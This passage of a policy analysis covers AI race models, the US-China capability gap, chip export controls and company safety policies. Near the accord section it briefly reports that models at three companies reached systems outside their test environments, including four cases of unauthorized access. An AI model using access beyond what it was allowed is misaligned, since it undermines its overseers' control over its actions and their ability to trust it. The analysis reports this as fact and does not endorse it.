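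Gan assumed the payoffs and the costs of monitoring, so the dates are only illustrations. The costs also leave out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. But the mechanism is plausible and a serious problem for AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a limit on new chips should help.

### When holding back offers no protection

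*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which two competitors can each deploy AGI, and the size of the possible disaster deters neither. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each side 200, and the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe:

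- Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80.

A competitor that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster does 400 in harm instead, deploying first is worth −110 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −160. Deploying first is still better by 50, because the larger disaster is equally bad for both sides.

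Tan calls this situation the suicide region. With a disaster of size 200, the region runs from a prize of about 17, where deploying first becomes better than following, to a prize of 150, where deploying becomes worthwhile in itself. With a disaster of size 400, it extends to a prize of about 283. A bigger disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which competitors knowingly act against their own interests.

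The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that the outcome is worth zero if nobody deploys. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, a competitor should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 38 percent likely to do so. If the loss would be 400, the threshold rises to 69 percent. The size of the disaster therefore affects the decision again, and trust that the rival will wait can prevent the race. Tan accepts that cooperation may be possible before a race begins, as three RAND researchers found in an earlier model, but assumes that this race is already under way.

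The calculation also assumes that both sides' systems are equally safe. If a competitor thinks its rival's system is only 50 percent likely to be safe, letting the rival deploy first is worth −100, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 50 to 70. If a disaster is worth −400, the advantage grows to 90. A worse disaster therefore gives a lab more reason to deploy first if it considers its rival's system less safe than its own, and more reason to let the rival go first if it considers its own system less safe.

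For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against Tan's view, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. But that call was for a joint slowdown, and it does not show that any lab would slow down alone.

Monitoring has mixed effects in this model. A leader that can see its rival is years away can wait. Near the end of the race, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower about 42 percent of the prize would remove the advantage of deploying first.

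### What a common rule could achieve

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also quantifies a race between companies. Three labs start with AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Getting there early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Safety research continues during the race, so slower labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability.

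| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximizes the labs' joint profits, without counting harm to the public. Labs racing for the same profits go almost four times as fast, mainly because each wants to take the prize from the others. The middle row is probably closer to what a country could do if it had to worry that a foreign rival might overtake it. But that rule would remove less than half as much risk as the unlimited rule.

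The figures for racing labs are inputs rather than findings. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. Among other things, Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months and that the danger ends once the labs reach the final level.

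The model assumes a race in which labs spend half of their compute on capability research. No strength of competition makes labs settle on that share if full-speed development would take less than about 13 months or carry a risk below about 12 percent. This limitation matters because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed. The model can still reproduce the race with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, and a common rule then lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

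If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this drop comes from the careful lab no longer adding to the danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had not slowed down at all. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

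More safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75 percent of their compute, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House's accord with AI companies, which includes safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

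Complete openness could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and the reason to race would disappear. This goes much further than showing rivals how far a lab has come. It would also give the findings to foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

### What the results depend on

In all of these models, a competitor has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes its rival hold back too or reduces the danger by itself. Competitors in Tan's model have neither reason, so they race. In the three-lab model, a lab that slows down alone has a small effect on both its rivals and the danger, so it achieves a little. This result seems likely to hold outside the models, and it supports common rules over individual promises.

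Faster detection usually helps too. The exceptions require extreme distrust, or a laggard that can still deploy something dangerous when it sees it is about to lose.

Whether a greater danger encourages restraint depends much more on the assumptions. It encourages restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a competitor's restraint can lower the risk, but not in Tan's model, where the rival is certain to deploy and the disaster is shared. In the example, if a disaster hurt only the competitor that caused it, deploying first would still be worth −30, but letting the rival deploy would be worth zero, so both would wait.

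In the models, competitors are also more alike than the United States and China are. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lose the same things in a disaster and agree on how likely it is. A government that thinks the risk is near zero will race, no matter how worried the other government is.

Equal top speeds also matter, because a lab that falls behind when its rival cheats can then never catch up. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab could do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that ratio, if the Chinese lab gained a three-month lead by cheating, the American lab could catch up in a little over three months, but the Chinese lab could never make up the same lead if the American lab cheated. China may therefore have more to gain from seeing inside American labs than the United States has from seeing inside Chinese ones.

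## How estimates of the gap have entered decisions

In models of AI races, competitors act on the gap they perceive. It is harder to tell whether governments and companies do the same, because officials usually cite the gap when defending a decision they have already made, and few documents show what they would have done under a different estimate. Timing gives some evidence, since an estimate can't have caused a decision that came before it. An estimate also probably mattered little if the same people would have made the same decision with a lead half or twice as long.

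### The chip controls of 2022

American policy on chip exports once aimed to keep the country a couple of generations of chips ahead of rivals, so a longer lead left room to sell better chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this approach in September 2022. He argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States needed the largest lead it could get in the most advanced chips.

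Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its export control office said the rules reflected Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Another law firm's analysis, Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022), also traces the rules to the speech.

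A goal about the gap therefore shaped this decision. But once the goal was the largest possible lead, no estimate of the gap could count against the controls, because a lead can always be larger. The controls were still limited in practice. Axios' *How the U.S. could squander its global AI lead* reports that Sullivan answered critics in 2023 by saying that the "vast majority" of chip sales to China were still allowed.

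The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave a military reason for restricting the chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that some of the people behind the policy feared that the first country to develop AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If so, they acted more on a belief about how much a lead would matter than on an estimate of how long it was. Transformer's account relies partly on the fact that several of them had worked at the same institutions, which is weak evidence of what persuaded them.

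### DeepSeek and the second Trump administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, as Transformer recounts. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican Party had promised it in its platform the previous summer, so Sacks was using new evidence about the gap to defend a decision that had already been made.

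Others used R1 to defend different policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that month that R1 made export controls more important. Nvidia opposed tighter controls and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suited its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

The new administration did change chip policy, but mostly because it had a different idea of winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If there is no imminent AGI to reach first, there is less reason to keep every good chip from China, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought "global dominance" through worldwide use of American technology. It also called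 for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI.

That same month, the administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

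Lutnick's explanation resembles the policy Sullivan had abandoned, because it treats selling chips to China as safe if America keeps better ones. But the gap in AI models doesn't explain why the government loosened its controls when it did. In July 2025, China was only about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, the shortest lag since 2023. A government that based its chip policy on that measure would have had more reason to tighten the controls.

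### One lead, several policies

Bessent cited the American lead for several purposes in 2026. In May, he said the United States could hold talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). Two weeks later, when reporters asked whether powerful models required more government measures, he said China was "trailing substantially" and that he wanted to balance innovation and safety, according to *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* (IANS).

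His September warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled away seems to have been aimed at Americans who object to data centers near their homes, according to The Straits Times. He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. These statements are compatible, since a country can be well ahead and still fear losing its lead. But the same lead was used to support talking to China, building data centers and refusing to pause.

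In May, Bessent also said he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. He thought the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. The model by Roussel and colleagues points the other way on the larger question of who will hold back, because in it a laggard is less willing to do so than a leader. Talks that don't require either side to slow down can't show which view is right.

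### The refusal to slow down

The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He did not say how long the lead was or how much a slowdown would shorten it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, saying it would let China overtake the United States. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and he had proposed limiting the slowdown so that China would not take the lead.

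Trump also had a reason to refuse regardless of the lead. He said critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also called the warnings a hoax during a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a conference, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. An estimate could matter more to Johnson, who accepted that AI needed some guardrails but did not want to lose America's edge, so strong evidence of a long lead might change his answer.

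According to Kumari, a White House report put the United States' share of the world's compute at 74 percent. Parrack argues from a compute advantage of this kind that the country has room to slow down, but the administration did not draw that conclusion.

Sacks gave a different answer to the executives who wanted to slow down, telling them to "go ahead". He wrote that he would support their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending to need permission. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in June that every month counted, because a voluntary slowdown by all the leading American labs would lose the country the same months as a legal limit. He may have expected them not to slow down, since he also accused them of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors and of worrying about lawsuits.

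China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Trump then wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). These statements gave each government some support for its belief that the other would not stop.

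### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of controls. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
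- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all of this and making sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. For now, the accord carries no penalties, and Trump calls it "morally binding".

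The accord's outside auditors resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, although he wants evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. The accord has nothing like his second step, a limit on the rate of progress. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

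Accidents seem to have influenced the accord more than any estimate of the gap did. Its clause on hacking followed reports from three of the signatories that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorized access. The accord's lack of a speed limit is poor evidence of how much the lead mattered, because Trump's doubts about the danger could explain it just as well as his wish to protect the lead.

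### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese governments' published descriptions, which are almost identical except that the Chinese version kept the term "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what it would have to tell the other.

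In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

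Concern about the lead may well have shaped what the two governments were willing to discuss. A hotline and shared testing methods leave the gap roughly as it is, so a government can accept them without knowing how large the gap is. It would need to know much more before agreeing to limit how fast it develops AI.

### What companies promise if a rival is less careful

AI companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the decision and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

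The reasoning is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another, which holds only when the other model is about as capable. Suppose a rival six months behind OpenAI releases a model with almost no safeguards. A criminal who needs the stronger model still has to get past OpenAI's protections, so relaxing them would add to the danger. OpenAI would therefore need a good estimate of the gap in the specific dangerous skill, such as hacking or biology, because an average over many tests could be misleading.

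If several labs adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. If three labs' safeguards blocked 95, 90 and 60 percent of dangerous requests, the first two could drop to just above 60 percent and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

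The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast of a rival's progress, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a public release.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic said it would delay development in the face of a serious risk of catastrophe if it believed it had a significant lead. It no longer promised to stop on its own if it lacked such a lead. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

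Here an estimate of the gap can directly change what a company does. But this may rarely happen, because the top American labs have been so close in 2026 that none could easily claim a significant lead. The company also makes the estimate itself, so a lab that wanted to keep developing its models would have a reason to conclude that its rivals were close behind, even while it told customers that its model was the best.

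### Releases hurried and held back

In the clearest case of a company acting on a gap, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explains that the company had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. This is Anthropic's own account, written after the decision, and the young company may have had other reasons to wait. But the explanation is specific, and it is unusual in treating a lead as a reason to hold back.

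OpenAI seems to have rushed GPT-4o out in May 2024. Executives wanted to present it before Google's annual developer conference, and safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish their tests in time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that September. OpenAI announced the model one day before the conference began. Because the deadline depended on Google's schedule and not on an estimate of who was ahead, two labs that knew exactly how good each other's models were could still rush in this way to win a week of attention.

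On January 17, three days before DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Altman said o3-mini would be out in about two weeks. After R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, on schedule. DeepSeek may have affected other products, or the decision to offer o3-mini to free users, but Altman's second statement, read alone, would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had changed o3-mini's release date.

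### The China race as an argument against regulation

American technology companies have cited China in arguments against regulation since at least 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer draws on research by its own reporter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others to document many later cases:

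- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.
- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every policy it proposed.

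Companies have also cited the race when asking the government for money. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

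It is much easier to show that companies used the argument than that it worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection in the veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of use. The Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organization New America, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark suggests that the argument is effective, but also that people use it for purposes that have little to do with AI.

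Many who make the argument may believe it. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the chip controls, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before he entered government, so he did not take up the subject to sell anything. Amodei has warned about China for years and has also asked for limits on his own industry, although Karpf suspects commercial motives there too. Transformer has its own connection to the policy, since its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported research groups that influenced Biden's policy.

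The claims can be sincere and still be inaccurate. Most are about what China wants and include no estimate of how far behind it is. Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI fits the country's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, which mentions only exploring ways to develop it. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's compute into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

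The argument can also affect what China does. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests how American claims about a race could make China more likely to join one, regardless of the size of the gap at the time.
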